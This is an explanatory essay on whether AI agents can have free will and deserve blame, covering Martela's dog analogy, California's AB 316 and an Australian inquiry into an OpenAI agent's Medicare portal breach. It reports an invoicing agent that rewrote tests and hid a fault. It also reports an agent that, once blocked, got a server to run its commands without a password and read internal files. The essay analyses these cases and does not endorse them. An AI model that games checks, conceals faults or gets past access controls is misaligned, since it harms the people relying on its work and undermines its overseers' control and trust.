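Frank Martela thinks that some current agents have functional free will, but he still holds their developers responsible. He told ZME Science that free will makes it "more possible to blame AI for what it has done" and to teach it to behave better. He compares this to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner must teach it to behave or keep it out of situations where it can do harm. Similarly, Martela says, we can blame a drone, but its developer has the main responsibility.

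Holding one party responsible for a harm doesn't have to reduce another's responsibility. If two burglars carry out a safe together, each is fully to blame for the theft. So even if an AI agent could deserve some blame, its developer might deserve just as much as if the AI deserved none.

The comparison with dogs is less helpful as evidence that the agent deserves any blame. Most people who scold a dog want it to stop biting and don't think it has done anything morally wrong. A dog also has one owner or household, whereas an AI agent has a developer that trained it, a firm that gave it a task and perhaps a customer who typed the request that led to the harm. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, the security executive Loris Degioanni points out that an agent's autonomy begins with the tasks, tools and access that people give it. That suggests asking who gave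 the agent what. The invoicing firm should answer for its decision to let the agent edit tests, and the developer should answer for the agent's readiness to cheat.

The developer's share may also be larger than a dog owner's, because a developer shapes nearly everything about its model, while a dog's instincts evolved long before the owner got it. Martela seems to accept this, since he says developers are in effect teaching AI moral rules and must take full responsibility for the rules they teach.

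### Blame as desert and blame as correction

People who scold a dog are using blame as correction, to change what it does next. This kind of blame requires only a target that can change. Blame as desert implies that the wrongdoer deserves a harsh response even if no good comes of it. Pereboom rejects blame of this kind for everyone, and on most views that accept it, it requires free will and moral understanding.

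For an AI agent, the two kinds of blame lead to different measures. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 copies of the invoicing agent and one of them hides a fault. The other 999 did nothing wrong, but they have the same weights and would probably have done the same in its place. To correct the behavior, the developer should retrain all 1,000, but to give the guilty what they deserve, it should single out the one copy that hid the fault, whose run may have ended hours ago and left only a log.

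It is hard to say what a **sanction** would take from that copy. It has no money to lose. Deleting it takes little from it if an identical copy carries on with its notes, and whether deletion harms it may depend on whether it can feel or cares about continuing. The firm could withdraw the copy's access to the accounts, which would make its goals harder to achieve, but the firm would also stop using a faulty drill, and that wouldn't be punishment. Sanctions also deter people who foresee them. An agent that reads in its instructions that the developer retrains agents that cheat might cheat less, or it might hide its cheating more carefully.

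When people apologize, they normally admit what they did, accept that it was wrong and promise to act differently. A language model can write all of this in a second, but the promise is hard for it to keep. Tomorrow's run won't have a record of it unless someone keeps the note in which the agent made it, and the developer may replace the model next week. The firm could promise to keep the note and supervise the agent, but that promise would be the firm's rather than the agent's.

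Retraining might look like reform. If blame is meant to correct the agent, there is no reason to continue it once retraining has worked. Someone who believes in desert will ask whether the retrained model still deserves blame for what the old one did. People usually think a reformed thief still deserves blame for his theft, since he is the same man and remembers it. A model with new goals and no record of the act has a much weaker connection to the culprit, and if the developer has kept the old weights, the old model is also a candidate for blame.

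These difficulties would remain even if everyone agreed that an agent was free and knew right from wrong, so proving that it had free will would not be enough to make punishing it sensible. People can correct an agent without that proof, just as Floridi and Sanders could classify machines as good or evil without blaming any of them.

The capacities List describes affect how to correct an agent. If its beliefs and goals control what it does, telling it that customers rely on the totals may be enough to correct it. If they don't, the explanation will change what it writes but not what it does.

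### California's AB 316

California has barred defendants, at least in civil cases, from arguing as a defense that the AI system made the decision. The ban, Assembly Bill 316, became law on 13 October 2025 after a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* applies when someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue in defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, so the law was a precaution.

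Two business groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill because they feared that courts would read it as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text addresses this by letting defendants present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of "any other person or entity".

If one of the 400 customers sued the invoicing firm in California for the $300 she overpaid, the firm couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent rewrote the test on its own initiative. It could still try to show that she never paid the bill, that nobody could have foreseen the fault or that the developer was partly to blame. She would also have to prove the rest of her case.

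The law stops defendants from using an AI's autonomy as an excuse, so a court never has to decide whether the agent chose freely. It doesn't imply that AI lacks autonomy or free will, and its definition of AI allows for systems with different levels of autonomy. The law does less about Matthias's gap, in which makers and operators escape responsibility because they couldn't foresee what the machine would do. A defendant in California may still make that argument.

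### The Medicare portal

A case in Australia tested these ideas. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

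The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", Live Science reported. This explanation takes the intentional stance, and it fits an agent that tried another way when it was blocked. But Albanese complained to OpenAI. He could describe the agent as a determined chooser and still hold the company answerable for it, as Martela's dog comparison would lead us to expect.

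Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered for the breach at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that he began with an apology and that Sam Altman, the head of the company, had declined to appear. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a public address. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon says the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. People decided to wait, so no theory of free will in machines could excuse the delay.

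Unlike an agent's apology, his was one the company could act on. He promised that OpenAI would notify victims at once, even with incomplete information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had just told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. One quick notice doesn't prove that a company has reformed, but outsiders can check whether it reports the next hack as quickly.

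Criminal law was harder to apply to the breach itself. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), a lawyer explains that hacking offences don't suit AI agents well, because an agent isn't a legal person and so can't have the intent or knowledge that the law requires. This leaves a responsibility gap, since OpenAI says the breach was unintentional and the law can't ascribe an intention to the agent that carried it out. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties.

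*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar problem in the United States, where the main hacking statute requires proof of human intent. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the statute to "AI agent operators".

In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model which does harm and haven't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Prosecutors would have to examine the company's precautions but could ignore the agent's state of mind. The offence is still only an option.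 Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose penalties.

Like a company, an AI system is an artificial agent that nobody can put in prison, which makes it hard to penalize. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that AI companies are too rich for fines to hurt them and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. His proposal would apply penalties to people they can affect, which would be necessary even if the company and its AI agent both had free will.

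### Which questions depend on free will

| Question | Does the answer depend on whether the agent has free will? |
|---|---|
| Who should compensate the customers? | No. It depends on who owed them care, what caused the loss and who could have foreseen it. |
| Did the developer take reasonable precautions? | No. |
| How can people prevent a repeat? | Only in part. The agent's abilities affect which methods work, but people can test the methods directly. |
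| Does the agent deserve blame? | Yes, and also on whether it has moral understanding. |
| Would it be just to punish the agent? | Yes, and also on whether it can lose anything that matters to it. |
| Does the agent's choice reduce the developer's blame? | Possibly, if the agent also has moral understanding and the developer no longer controls it. |

Courts and parliaments mostly need to answer the first three questions, and those in California and Australia have looked for answers without a theory of free will. Sceptics about free will can answer the fourth and fifth questions directly, because they think nobody deserves blame in the basic sense. Everyone else has to find out both whether the agent chose and what it understands.

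The last question could become more important if developers release agents that they can no longer retrain or recall. But a developer that did this would be responsible for choosing to release an agent that no one could correct.
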